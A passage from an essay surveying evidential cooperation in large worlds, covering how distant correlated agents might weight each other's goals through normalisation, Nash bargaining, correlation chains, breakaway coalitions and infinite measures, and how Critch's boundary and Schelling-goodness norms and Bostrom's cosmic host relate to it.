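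Oesterheld found variance normalisation more promising. It scales utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, and under certain assumptions it is the only rule that gives everyone equal voting power. Lukas Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains that because little is usually at stake for value systems that are hard to benefit, the rule makes it especially important to help them on the rare occasions when somebody can. But it doesn't help the rich farm. If all sixteen ways of planting the four plots are equally likely, a crate of apples counts for about 1.9 crates of beans, and A again gets 52.

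This is Treutlein's case against choosing a compromise by normalisation. His own example is a game in which variance normalisation moves one player from 0 to −1. The example is a bit unfair, because 0 was already the best that player could do, so no deal could have helped it. But the unequal farms can gain from trade if plots can be divided. If A used 30% of its first plot for beans and all the other land grew apples, A would get 66 crates and B would get 21. Both would be better off than alone, but both normalisations select a different deal, which A would refuse. Treutlein concludes that cooperators should first look for an outcome that benefits everyone and then work out which weights produce it.

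### Counting heads and counting resources

Normalisation addresses how to compare one agent's utility with another's, but the weights can also depend on how many agents hold each goal, or how much power they have. One option is to weight each goal by the number of agents who hold it, so that a goal held by a thousand agents gets a thousand times the weight of a goal held by one. Another is to weight each goal by the resources its supporters contribute.

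The participation constraint favours weighting agents by their resources, at least up to a point. Suppose that a billion weak agents share one goal and a single very powerful agent has another. If every agent counts equally, the powerful agent's goal gets almost no weight, and the others can do little for it, so it should keep its resources for itself. Weighting by power can keep such agents in the compromise, but it also gives them more of what they want just because they are powerful.

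Oesterheld suggests requiring that everyone gain equally from the compromise. This runs into the problem of scale again, but the consequences are milder. In the original farm example, both farms gain 6 crates from equal weights. If we count each crate of apples as 1.5, A's gain is 9 and B's is 6. To equalize the gains on this new scale, A would have to get about 10.7 crates and B 13. The arbitrary choice of scale leaves A with over a crate less, but A still gets far more than 6.

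But he doesn't think equal gains are quite right. If many others who share your goal have already joined the compromise, your goal will benefit whether or not you join, so you might gain nothing extra by joining. He therefore thinks a goal's gains should probably be proportional to the resources its supporters invest. It is also unclear what to measure the gains against. You could compare the full compromise with no compromise, with what your decision theory leads you to expect if you alone decide to defect, or with a compromise among everyone except you. He leaves this choice to further research.

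### Weights chosen before the facts are known

Whether a deal counts as a gain for an agent also depends on what the agents know when they make it. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each get a remote control for a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each can press a button that sends cake to itself or one that sends 20% more cake to the other agent, but not both.

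Suppose the smaller amount is one cake, worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to an agent who doesn't. Before the agents know what the machine makes, both flavours are equally likely. If both keep their cake, each can expect 1.5. If they use equal weights, all the cake goes to whoever likes it more. That agent gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4, and the other gets nothing, so each can expect 2.2.

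Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Equal weights now give agent 1 nothing, though it could have had 1 by keeping its cake, so it seems more natural to count agent 1's utility double. Each agent would then send cake to the other, which gives agent 1 a value of 1.2 and agent 2 a value of 2.4. But if they always adjusted the weights like this, each could expect only 1.8 before learning the flavour. Both would rather have committed in advance to equal weights that are updateless, meaning that they stay the same whichever flavour comes up.

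Oesterheld doubts that this would often matter in practice. To know that a compromise is bad for you overall, you would need to know what choices cooperators face all over the multiverse and how those choices affect your values. Knowing that it's bad for your values in your own part of the multiverse is not enough. Treutlein lets his agents judge a deal after they have learned their own values and circumstances, and adds that even updateless agents must start from some beliefs that make the deal look good.

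This leaves open how much an agent should disregard. If it disregards only its local circumstances, it may still know that its goal is rare or has powerful supporters, and will want weights that reflect this. If it also disregards what it wants, it arrives at something like Alexander's equal weighting of the strong and the weak. But a paperclip maximiser may never have been in doubt about wanting paperclips. It can accept that updateless agents keep the bargains they would have made and still deny that it would have agreed to equal weights.

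### The case for Nash bargaining

Treutlein treats ECL as a bargaining problem, although he grants that nobody actually bargains. His model has a set of players, the options each has for helping the others, and a disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no deal. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest *product* of the players' gains over the disagreement point.

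In the original farm example, the disagreement point is 6 crates each. If both get 12, the product of the gains is 6 × 6 = 36. If A gets 16 and B gets 7, it is 10 × 1 = 10. No division of the plots gives a product above 36, so the solution is 12 each. If each crate of apples again counts as 1.5, the products become 9 × 6 = 54 and 15 × 1 = 15, and the solution is the same. Changing an agent's scale multiplies every product by the same number, so it can't change which outcome has the largest product. With the unequal farms, A would use about a third of its first plot for beans and the rest of the land would grow apples. This gives A about 65 crates and B 24, compared with the 60 and 6 they had alone.

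The chosen outcome determines the weights. For the unequal farms, a crate of apples counts as much as exactly 3.5 crates of beans. A's first plot is then worth the same whether it grows apples or beans, so the weighted sum alone doesn't determine how A should divide it. Oesterheld found the same difficulty in an example with cakes, where no weights reliably produced gains for everyone. The difficulty disappears when the trade-offs change smoothly, because each outcome then has its own weights.

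A few axioms are enough to single out Nash's solution. The deal should leave no player worse off than having no deal, and no other deal should make one player better off without making another worse off. Rescaling a player's utility function or swapping the players' names should make no difference. If some options are removed but the one the players would have chosen remains, they should still choose it. Treutlein prefers to replace this last axiom with one by the economist Terje Lensberg, which says that if some players' shares are fixed and the rest renegotiate among themselves, they should settle on what they already had. Models of haggling in which players take turns making offers, with some chance that the talks break down, also support Nash's solution. As this chance shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches Nash's.

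The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which every player gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. Treutlein objects that it ignores how many players share a goal. Suppose two players have the same goal, a third has a different one, and they have one unit of surplus to divide. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives half to each goal, while Nash gives two-thirds to the shared goal, the same total the pair would have received if they had wanted different things.

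Nash's solution thus depends partly on how many players hold each set of values, and the version for players who don't know each other's values takes this into account explicitly. Each player has a type, meaning its values and circumstances. The solution weights each type's gains by that type's initial probability, so splitting a type into two identical ones makes no difference. In one of Treutlein's examples, three-quarters of players are expected to have one goal and a quarter the other. A deal raises the common goal from 0.75 to 0.92 and the rare goal from 0.25 to 0.39.

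How much an agent gains from compromise depends heavily on how common it expects other goals to be. Treutlein works through a case with two types of agents that mirror each other, in which utility grows with the square root of resources. His formula implies that if each type thinks the other is as common as itself, it expects 41% more utility from the deal than from acting alone. If each thinks that only a quarter of the others have the other goal, the gain falls to about 5%, and at a tenth it is below 1%. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of resources and there are a billion units of resources, the gains in the same three cases are about 93%, 30% and 9%. So an agent that expects most others to share its goals may have little reason to compromise, even under a rule it considers fair.

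Nash's solution also needs a disagreement point, and it isn't obvious what that should be for agents who never negotiate. The natural choice is the outcome in which everyone pursues only their own goals, though Treutlein separately worries about groups that break away. In 1953, Nash proposed a different one, for which the players choose the disagreement actions that most improve their bargaining position. In one of Treutlein's examples, this leaves one player with 2.75, although both would have had 3 if they had ignored each other. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes similar rules, which base payoffs on imaginary contests between two camps that each maximise their own utility minus the other's. Treutlein thinks that threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody can make one explicitly, but he regards the choice of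 disagreement point as unresolved.

### Whether agents without contact would find the same rule

A rule helps only if distant cooperators adopt it too, and evidential reasoning by itself doesn't narrow the options much. Treutlein uses Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, which is roughly a set of shared beliefs about how everyone's choices are correlated, under which nobody expects to do better by choosing differently. Suppose both farms believe that they will either both follow the plan that gives A 16 crates and B 7, or both grow only their own crop. Then B should follow the plan, because 7 crates are better than 6. But similar beliefs would support 12 crates each, 7 for A and 16 for B, or even the wasteful 11 each. Treutlein proves that such beliefs can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as not cooperating.

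The agents therefore need a focal point (also called a Schelling point), an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without communicating. Two strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main station. Treutlein argues that Nash's solution could play this role. It is simple, its axioms are plausible, and economists found it before its rivals, so others in the multiverse might find it first too. His Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers on it as on Kalai–Smorodinsky. He admits that Nash's fame and the solution's head start may explain part of the gap. The papers also all come from economists on one planet who read each other's work, so they are closer to a single observation than to thousands.

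Other work suggests that a different history could have led to a different norm. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies economies in which agents can impose an outcome that violates the social norm, at a cost to themselves. Depending on the technological assumptions, the bargaining norm that is easiest for a society to sustain may be Nash's solution, Kalai–Smorodinsky, an equal split of the money, or something else. If civilisations differ in these respects, their members may grow up with different ideas about which division is the obvious one.

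The few people who have worked on this problem haven't agreed either. Oesterheld leaned towards equal gains and thought variance normalisation worth pursuing. Stuart Armstrong, who has written a series of posts on acausal trade, proposed scaling each player's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and that player's best possible outcome is 1, then maximising the sum. Treutlein rejects this because it can leave some players worse off. The three disagree even though they share many assumptions and could read one another's work. Superintelligences would have much longer to think and might all see that one rule is best, but only if there is a best rule to find. The axioms so far rest on judgements about what seems plausible or fair.

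To reach the same compromise, agents must apply the same rule to the same facts. Treutlein assumes that all players start from the same probabilities about who exists and what they want. He considers this unrealistic, at least for humans, and says that dropping it might reduce the gains from trade or break the analysis altogether. Agents can also interpret the same rule differently. For the unequal farms, Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A about 63 crates and B about 33 if "the largest possible gain" covers everything the land could produce. If it covers only outcomes that leave the other farm no worse off than it would be alone, the rule gives A about 65 and B 24, the same as Nash.

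Gloor, in his piece for the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns about a related mistake he calls "superrationalizing", in which you think you are following one rule but another guides your behaviour. He imagines people with popular goals who decide that a crude rule is good enough, such as doing whatever benefits many value systems. They expect everyone else to be equally crude, which would suit them. But people with unusual goals aren't tempted by the crude rule, so they won't adopt it. In the farm example, A might be convinced by an argument for counting apples at 1.5 and assume that B is too. If it convinced A only because it favours apples, B has probably been convinced by an argument for counting beans at 1.5, and both end up with 11 crates.

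That mistake does little harm, since 11 crates are much better than 6, but other mistakes do more. If A gives its own goal a weight of 0.8 while B uses equal weights, all four plots grow apples and B gets nothing. Treutlein leaves open, among other questions, how much cooperators would typically lose by using different rules and which values would lose most.

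## Whether all agents belong to the same compromise

Before agents can weight one another's goals, they need to know whose goals to include. One reader of the think tank proposal doubted that the agents correlated with you are the same ones correlated with me. The reader concluded that each of us could solve ethics for ourselves, but that nobody could solve it for everyone unless all agents were correlated with each other to exactly the same degree.

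The proposal's author answered that the cooperators share superrationality itself, and that anyone who understands it and wants the distant gains will try to work out what everybody wants and then serve the resulting compromise. The reader replied that they fully accepted superrationality but would still defect against the author in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because they didn't believe their decisions were correlated. This is a good reply, because two people can agree that you should cooperate with those who decide as you do and still have no reason to cooperate with each other.

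### Three agents in a chain

Suppose A and C think about cooperation in unrelated ways, B is equally likely to follow A's line of thought or C's, and each of them cooperates half the time. B is then 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if A does than if A doesn't. B's choice therefore has a correlation of 0.5 with A's, and likewise with C's, but A's and C's choices are uncorrelated.

Now assume that each agent weights every goal in proportion to its correlation with the agent who holds it, counting its correlation with itself as 1. A's correlations are 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.5, so A gives its own goal a weight of 1/1.5, or 0.67. Here are all the weights:

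| Agent | Weight on A's goal | Weight on B's goal | Weight on C's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Nobody has shown that weights should follow correlation like this, though the rule fits the simplest case. In Oesterheld's calculation for a single partner, a correlation of 0.5 means that giving up 1 unit is worthwhile only if the partner gains more than 2. Giving one's own values twice the weight of the partner's produces the same threshold. He leaves open whether stronger correlation also makes agents more worth helping in larger networks, and whether cooperators would form clusters based on how strongly they correlate. He acknowledges that his own proposal, the same impartial weights for everyone, relies largely on examples with perfect correlation.

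If the rule is right, these agents have three different compromises. A and C give no weight to each other's goals. B's goal gets the most weight, a total of 1.17 across the three agents compared with 0.92 for each of the other goals, because B resembles more of the agents.

B can't bring A and C into the same compromise. Benefits seem to travel along a chain in Oesterheld's circle of six players, where each can help only the next, but the circle works because each player's choice is evidence about what the player behind, who is the one able to help them, will do. Only correlations between single pairs matter. Suppose each of our three agents can give up 1 unit to produce 3 units for one of the others. If A helps B, A gives up 1 unit and gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units in expectation. If A helps C, A also gives up 1 unit, but this is no evidence that C will do anything for A. A doesn't have to help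 C to keep B's help either, because B has its own reason to help A.

The chain could merge all three if the agents gave weight to the aims that others have *adopted*, instead of to what they originally wanted. B has adopted a compromise in which C's goal has a weight of 0.25, so A's compromise would start to include C's goal, at a weight of 0.08 after one round. If all three kept revising their aims like this, they would end up with the same weights: 0.3 for A's goal, 0.4 for B's and 0.3 for C's. But ECL gives A no reason to revise its aims this way. B serves C's goal only to get help with its own, so A does B no favour by serving C. A would have a reason if the agents had rewritten their final values, as the members of Alexander's pact do, because B would then want C's goal for its own sake.

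Oesterheld's warning against narrow rules about whom to help is a weak objection here, because if A and B both follow the rule "help those you are correlated with", B still helps A. But a real agent would be unsure whom it was correlated with, and would probably give C's goal some small weight to be safe. Every agent's compromise would then include everyone's goals, but the weights would still differ between compromises.

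At least the agents are unlikely to work against each other. Oesterheld considers whether your cooperating could make some agents *less* likely to cooperate, and finds that this effect is limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Any number of agents can be perfectly correlated, but the average correlation in a very large group can't be much below zero.

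### Whether agents who decide alike also want the same things

A, B and C at least had different goals. If agents were correlated only with others that shared their goals, each agent's compromise would contain only its own values.

Oesterheld discusses the worry that we might be correlated only with near-copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our values and so have nothing to trade with us. He is sceptical, though he grants that firm conclusions are difficult without an agreed, formal decision theory. He argues that a very wide range of minds could share a decision theory. Two agents can both use evidential decision theory while estimating probabilities differently and wanting different things. He also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agree that non-causal considerations matter for decisions but have quite different values.

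This shows that people can share a decision theory without sharing values, but not that their decisions are correlated, which requires more than a shared theory. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably can't guide those of advanced superintelligences either.

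In a June 2023 essay, Jim Buhler explains why agents whose decisions are correlated might also share values. (He later added that the essay doesn't necessarily reflect his current views, and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.) In his account, two agents' decisions are linked only if they have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in sufficiently similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. The most likely explanation for all three is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design, which also shapes what agents value. He compares this to finding two animals that look and behave exactly alike. They are probably related, although unrelated species do sometimes evolve similar forms.

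Buhler also imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Her choice is surely more likely to match the one she would have made before lunch than the choice of a superrational stranger elsewhere in the multiverse who has no common origin with her. But he thinks that even the link to her earlier self is fragile, because her beliefs may depend on her mood or on who is talking to her.

Fragile correlations reduce the losses from compromise as well as the gains, though. If Alice is only weakly correlated with other agents who share her values, few of them will stop pursuing those values when she does, so she loses less by compromising. The main threat to a wide compromise is that correlation might fall sharply as values diverge.

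### How much correlation a deal needs

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out the conditions for a deal between agents in different positions. In one example, Alice wants paperclips and lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples and lives where both cost $6. Alice can therefore make 6 staples for every paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make 1 paperclip for every staple he gives up. Each thinks that joining a deal makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to join.

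With only Alice and Bob, no deal is good for both. A deal could be good for both only if their influences on each other, multiplied by the benefit each can provide per unit given up, came to more than 1. Here the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06. Changing how much Bob gives can't help, because whatever improves the deal for Alice makes it worse for Bob.

Now suppose there are huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob. The paperclips that Alice herself gives up hardly matter any more compared with those that other paperclip maximisers give up, because when she joins, each of them is 20 percentage points more likely to join too. The same is true of Bob and the other staple maximisers. So each side's influence on the other kind has to be divided by its influence on its own kind. The result is now (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5, and a deal is possible.

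Halving all these correlations would leave the answer at 1.5, so fragility alone doesn't rule out a deal. But if each side were ten times as correlated with its own kind as with the other, the benefits would have to multiply to more than 100 instead of 6.

In Treutlein's model, the gains from compromise could shrink quickly as agents become less correlated with those who have other values. He argues that doubts about whether others are similar enough to you can be modeled in the same way as doubts about how common their values are. He considers two types of agent whose utility grows with the square root of resources. If you are a third as correlated with the other type as with your own, the effect is the same as expecting only a quarter of the others to belong to it. The gain is again about 5%, and you would spend a tenth of your resources on the other type's goal. If you are a tenth as correlated,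 the gain is about 0.5%, and you would spend about 1% of your resources on that goal. Each agent would then have its own compromise, barely different from what it already wanted.

Finnveden suggests a way to widen the group. It's hard to say which of Bob's choices corresponds to Alice's choice to make staples, because their situations are so different. But Alice can also choose *how to decide*. She can follow a procedure that looks for a joint plan from which every participant expects to benefit, or just pursue her own goal. Neither option is specific to her situation, so agents who otherwise have little in common may face the same choice.

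This could answer the reader who would defect. However, someone who resolves to follow the procedure still has to act on it later. When the time comes to give something up, they must decide whether to make that particular sacrifice, and far fewer agents face a similar decision. An agent that can bind its future choices avoids the problem, but humans are not very good at binding theirs.

### Correlations that nobody can check

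Finnveden's test uses what each side *believes* about its influence. If the staple maximisers thought their influence on the paperclip maximisers was 2 percentage points instead of 10, the result would be 0.3 and there would be no deal. Even very good reasoners might not find the right numbers, because it's possible that none exist.

Suppose Alice and Bob are now programs that can read each other's code but can't fully predict what it will do. Alice considers committing to cooperate with any program that meets a certain condition. Her rules of thumb suggest that Bob would respond badly, so she decides against it. Bob's rules of thumb suggest that he would have responded well. Since Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested. Both programs can go on missing opportunities like this without learning that anything is wrong.

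If two programs, Alice and Bob, disagreed about a digit of pi, they could calculate it, but no calculation could settle a disagreement about what Bob would have done if Alice's code had produced a different output. Given its code and its input, a program can produce only one output, so the alternative was mathematically impossible, although neither program knew this in advance. Alice and Bob could therefore agree about everything that can be checked and still disagree about how strongly they are correlated.

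Programs that interact repeatedly could occasionally cooperate at random and see what happens, but agents in separate parts of the multiverse can't correct each other this way because they never observe the results. Perhaps the methods that work best on questions with checkable answers also lead all good reasoners to the same estimates of correlation. If not, even superintelligences may disagree about who belongs in the compromise.

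### When a subgroup does better alone

Even perfectly correlated agents may have reason not to include everyone in a compromise. Treutlein gives an example with three players, who each get 3 if they all pursue only their own goals. Instead of producing 3 for itself, player 1 can produce 2.5 for itself and 2.5 for player 2, or 2 for each of the three players. Player 2 has the equivalent options. Player 3 can produce at most 0.5 for each of the others.

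The Nash bargaining solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. But if players 1 and 2 compromise only with each other, they get 5 each, so they have reason to leave player 3 out. Player 3 then gets 3, the same as without any cooperation. This outcome is stable, meaning no subgroup can make all its members better off by breaking away.

Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists when agents' utilities add up across the parts of the world. This assumes that a subgroup considering leaving expects the others to respond with whichever efficient compromise is worst for it. If it expects them only to pursue their own goals, there may be no stable outcome. In another of his examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 without cooperation. Player 3 gets 15 because it happens to benefit from what players 1 and 2 do for themselves. If players 1 and 2 instead pursue a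 goal they share, they get 8 each and player 3 gets only 5. No outcome gives players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15.

Finnveden describes a similar game with money. Two players can each pay $1 to give the other $3, but each payment also takes $1 from a third player. If they both pay, they each gain $2 and the third player loses $2. The third player can add $1 to each of their gains by giving up $1 more, which brings the total gain for all three to $3. This is less than the $4 the pair gains without the third player's help, so the pair can't fully compensate the third player and still keep $4. The third player's best hope may be to help anyway, as evidence that the pair will return some of the money. Finnveden is not sure it would be reasonable to believe this.

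One could reply that excluding someone here is evidence that others exclude you elsewhere. In Treutlein's first example, player 3 has so little to offer that players 1 and 2 would lose almost nothing if it excluded them. In a larger world, however, agents who are in player 1's position in one deal might be in player 3's position in another. If they had to choose a policy before knowing their position, and a unit of utility counted the same in each position, the Nash solution would give them 4.78 on average, while leaving player 3 out would give them 4.33. Updateless agents would therefore include player 3 if they were willing to disregard what they know about their own position, but an agent that has always known it was player 1 may not be willing to do that.

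### Infinitely many agents

These examples and Oesterheld's calculations have a finite number of agents, although most multiverse theories imply that there are infinitely many. Oesterheld calls the complications of infinity severe, but he expects that solving them would preserve most of the conclusions of finite ethics.

One complication is that an agent can no longer say what share of the others hold a given goal. Suppose infinitely many agents want less suffering and infinitely many want more art. The shares needn't be equal, because they depend on the order in which you count the agents. The same is true of whole numbers. In the usual order (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), every second number is even. If you list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, every number still appears exactly once, but only every third number is even.

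To get a definite share, you need a measure, which is a rule for how much each part of an infinite collection counts. In ordinary infinite space, you could count the agents inside a larger and larger sphere, and if space is much the same everywhere, it wouldn't matter where you put the centre. But this doesn't work for separate universes with no distance between them. Alexander's assumption that simpler universes exist "more" also supplies a measure, which gives more weight to goals that are common in simple universes.

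The lack of a measure might not prevent deals altogether. In Finnveden's test, the numbers of agents on the two sides cancel out, because a lopsided deal can make up for unequal numbers. But the agents still need to know the numbers to agree on how lopsided the deal should be. Even in a finite world, he notes, they may disagree about the numbers, because each side can take its own existence as evidence that agents like itself are common. In an infinite world, they can also disagree because they use different measures.

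### Local bubbles or one economy

The LessWrong commenter expected trade among superintelligences to produce a single utility function. One objection was that local bubbles would form instead of one economy. In ECL, these bubbles would consist of agents who reason alike rather than agents who are close in space, since none of the agents can reach each other anyway.

The bubbles would have sharp edges only if agents were strongly correlated within each group and hardly at all between groups. This might happen if minds come from a few very different origins, or if values fall into a small number of clusters. Treutlein leaves open whether agents fall into such groups or each agent is its own kind. If minds vary gradually, each agent may be correlated with similar agents but hardly at all with very different ones, much as people in a chain of villages can understand the next village's dialect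 but not the dialect at the other end. There would then be no separate bubbles, but also no single compromise that includes all agents.

On Earth, overlapping markets can become one economy because goods pass from one market to another. In ECL, B can't pass on to C what it gets from A. Superintelligences that trade by predicting each other might get around this limit. For example, A could help C on the condition that C helps B and B helps A. The objection is therefore stronger against ECL than against the kind of trade the commenter had in mind. But even these superintelligences might form smaller groups if that is better for their members.

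### Doubts that more knowledge would remove

Buhler concludes that Alice can't find out what the agents correlated with her want, so she should probably act as if she had never heard of ECL. Oesterheld's reply to objections like this is that you don't know how common your own values are either, and since people on Earth value such different things, you shouldn't assume that yours are more common elsewhere than theirs. This is a good reply if the agents correlated with you are a representative sample of all cooperators. But if agents who share your values are more likely to be correlated with you, your values will be more common among them than among cooperators in general.

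Not knowing what others want makes it hard to find the compromise, but it doesn't show that there is more than one. If agents knew everything about each other except what the others will decide, they would no longer have to guess what others want, but A and C would still be uncorrelated, and players 1 and 2 would still do better without player 3. Unequal correlations and breakaway groups are reasons to think that there are many compromises, unless agents are so updateless that they disregard their own positions. More knowledge also wouldn't settle disagreements about correlation if the estimates depend on rules of thumb that can't be tested. Infinity is a reason to think that there are many compromises if several measures are equally good, because each leads to a different compromise. If only one measure is correct, agents may just have trouble finding it.

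## Shared norms in place of a shared utility function

Agents who follow different compromises might still share some rules. Two households can disagree completely about how to spend their money and still both refrain from burgling their neighbours. If distant agents converged on norms like this one (standards of behaviour that they expect each other to follow), the argument for a universal morality could survive in a weaker form that doesn't require everyone to maximise the same function. The problem of weights would also seem to go away, since agents can follow a rule against burglary without knowing how much their neighbours' goals count.

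Critch (2023) makes this case in *Acausal normalcy*. He thinks stories about acausal trade dwell too much on deals between two parties. In his view, a civilisation would do better to work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values and produce that, because many others would then reward it at once. He adds that this economy is part of a society whose members can agree on rules against harming third parties or refuse certain kinds of trade. The prevalence of a practice and approval of it would reinforce each other, because common practices are natural focal points for agreement.

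### Agreeing on a norm without meeting

Agents who predict each other by simulation risk an infinite loop. Critch's alternative is for them to write out arguments about each other, and he relies on a result called Payor's Lemma. Write ☐x for "x can be proved", and let x be "all of us keep the norm". Suppose it is provable that the agents are disposed as follows: if they can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true, then they keep the norm. In symbols, this is ☐(☐x → x) → x. It follows in six lines that they keep it:

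1. x → (☐x → x), because if x is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
2. ☐x → ☐(☐x → x), because anyone with a proof of x can extend it using line 1.
3. ☐(☐x → x) → x, which is the agents' disposition.
4. ☐x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ☐(☐x → x), because lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

So reasoning about other people's reasoning about a norm can end. Critch believes moral philosophers have been doing something like this all along, by asking what beings who reflect on how to behave would conclude.

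But the lemma works for any x. A review posted under *Acausal normalcy* suggests that, for all we know, most civilisations in the multiverse hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them. If agents had the right disposition towards a ban on spirals, the same six-line proof would show that they follow it. We therefore can't use the lemma to predict which norms agents will have, and agents in separate universes can't inspect each other for the disposition. The reviewer also doubts that proofs are the right model, since searching for them is intractable and nobody has found a natural way to extend such arguments far beyond simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma.

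### Why Critch puts boundaries first

To identify particular norms, Critch looks for something almost any agent would have reason to think about, and settles on boundaries. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. His examples are cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls, lasting separations between social groups, and national borders. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side.

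Critch thinks "copy each season's fashions" seems shallower than "get my consent before entering my home" because only the second is a boundary norm. Other boundary norms are less obvious. If you let somebody influence your beliefs, they should give you true and helpful ones. On the largest scale, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and civilisations we can never meet should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. Critch says he is not arguing hard here for the special importance of boundaries.

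One reader asked why civilisations wouldn't simply work out their utility functions and merge them. Critch replied that committing to a merger makes you vulnerable. You first have to settle how to combine the utilities, for example by adding or multiplying them, and your partner may have rewritten itself with wildly exaggerated preferences to exploit the merger. If two farms agreed to maximise the sum of their stated utilities, the owner who wanted beans could start counting every crate of beans as a hundred, and both farms would grow only beans. Even a merger that looks fair might fail if some of the civilisations would do better by merging against the rest. Each agent therefore has to decide whether, how and how far to merge, and Critch regards these as questions about boundaries.

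He also cites an observation by Scott Garrabrant, who wrote a series of posts on "geometric rationality", that adding utilities is like having no boundary and multiplying them is like having one. In the example of the unequal farms, adding normalised utilities left the rich farm A with less than it got alone. Nash's solution, which multiplies gains, can't leave a farm worse off than it was alone.

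But Nash's solution protects A only if everyone already agrees which plots are A's. If B had an equally good claim to A's first plot, the outcome without a deal would be 40 crates for A and 76 for B, instead of 60 and 6, and any bargain would start from there. Critch is right that a question about boundaries comes before the merger, but his definition doesn't answer it, because a causal separation between two plots doesn't determine who owns them.

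### Who has reason to respect a boundary

Another reader found it simpler to think about preferences. He wants people to stay out of his house far more than he wants them to wear clothes he likes, and that might fully explain the difference between the two norms. If so, boundary norms are just a rough guide to what agents want most, and we still need a way to weigh their wants. Critch's partial answer is that anyone can notice a fence or a membrane, whatever they want, so it is easy to imagine many others reflecting on the same norm. This makes boundaries good focal points, even if they matter only because agents care about them.

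A third commenter thought that boundaries exist in practice because people make trouble for anyone who crosses them. This reason disappears when one side is much stronger. The reviewer similarly argues that a paperclip maximiser that follows acausal norms might be kind to humans, but that agents with less to fear from others have less reason to be kind. It also isn't clear who the relevant others are. Humans may not be advanced enough to count, or our treatment of animals may already have marked us as defectors, whom others are free to treat as we treat animals.

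In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy*, one reader considered the effects of differences in power. Even a very powerful being can't be sure that nothing stronger exists, and others may punish it out of pride, even when doing so harms them. The reader saw no reason why these considerations should exactly cancel out its advantage, and so brought weights back into the discussion of norms, concluding that the norms of powerful beings should get more weight, though a little less than in proportion to their power.

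### A question for every civilisation

Critch gave a fuller argument three years later in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He imagines separately asking every member of a vast and varied population of intelligent beings whether some behaviour is good or bad. They all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. He calls this answer the cosmic Schelling answer, and it can differ from what they would say if asked for their own opinion.

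His main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as violating the resource boundaries of an agent "capable of mutual coordination", without permission and in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. A norm against stealing helps a civilisation function because plans depend on resources being where you left them, while it is hard to describe a flourishing civilisation that officially considers stealing good. Diverse minds could all notice this asymmetry and expect others to notice it too, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer to whether stealing is good or bad. The same reasoning applies to relations between groups, and between groups of groups.

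Critch's conclusion is weaker than convergence of final values, adopted aims or conduct. "Stealing is bad" means only that stealing counts against a plan, other things being equal, and an agent may recognise the Schelling answer without endorsing it or acting on it. In one of Critch's examples, about 1% of the population somewhat follows a norm and the other 99% has no norm on the matter, yet the norm could still be the Schelling answer if its usefulness is easy to work out. Critch does offer reasons to act on the answer, such as attracting partners and avoiding enemies, but these apply most directly to agents who might meet. For agents who never will, the reason must again come from correlated reasoning.

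Simple reasons may also mislead. Critch describes a population in which 10% would call something good for a simple reason, 20% would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason that is hard to grasp. Someone who knew only the simple reasons would guess that it is bad, and might well be wrong.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* argued that the word "stealing" combines two things and that, if asked about them separately, many civilisations might naturally answer that stealing from your own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch had already addressed such civilisations in the essay, arguing that they accept the norm against stealing within their own sphere and can see that any wider sphere of cooperation would need it too. This is persuasive for groups that might one day form a larger one, but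 less so for groups that never could, because they would have no larger civilisation for the norm to benefit.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom says less about what the norms would be and more about how they might arise. His draft outline *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whichever entities' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, and that there may be cosmic norms that relate to it roughly as the Geneva Convention relates to countries. He also argues that we would have both moral and prudential reasons to respect these norms.

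Bostrom describes a range of possible relations among the members of the host, from conflict or a failure to coordinate, through separate goals that don't interfere with one another, to close cooperation or complete unity. He suggests several ways they could become more cohesive.

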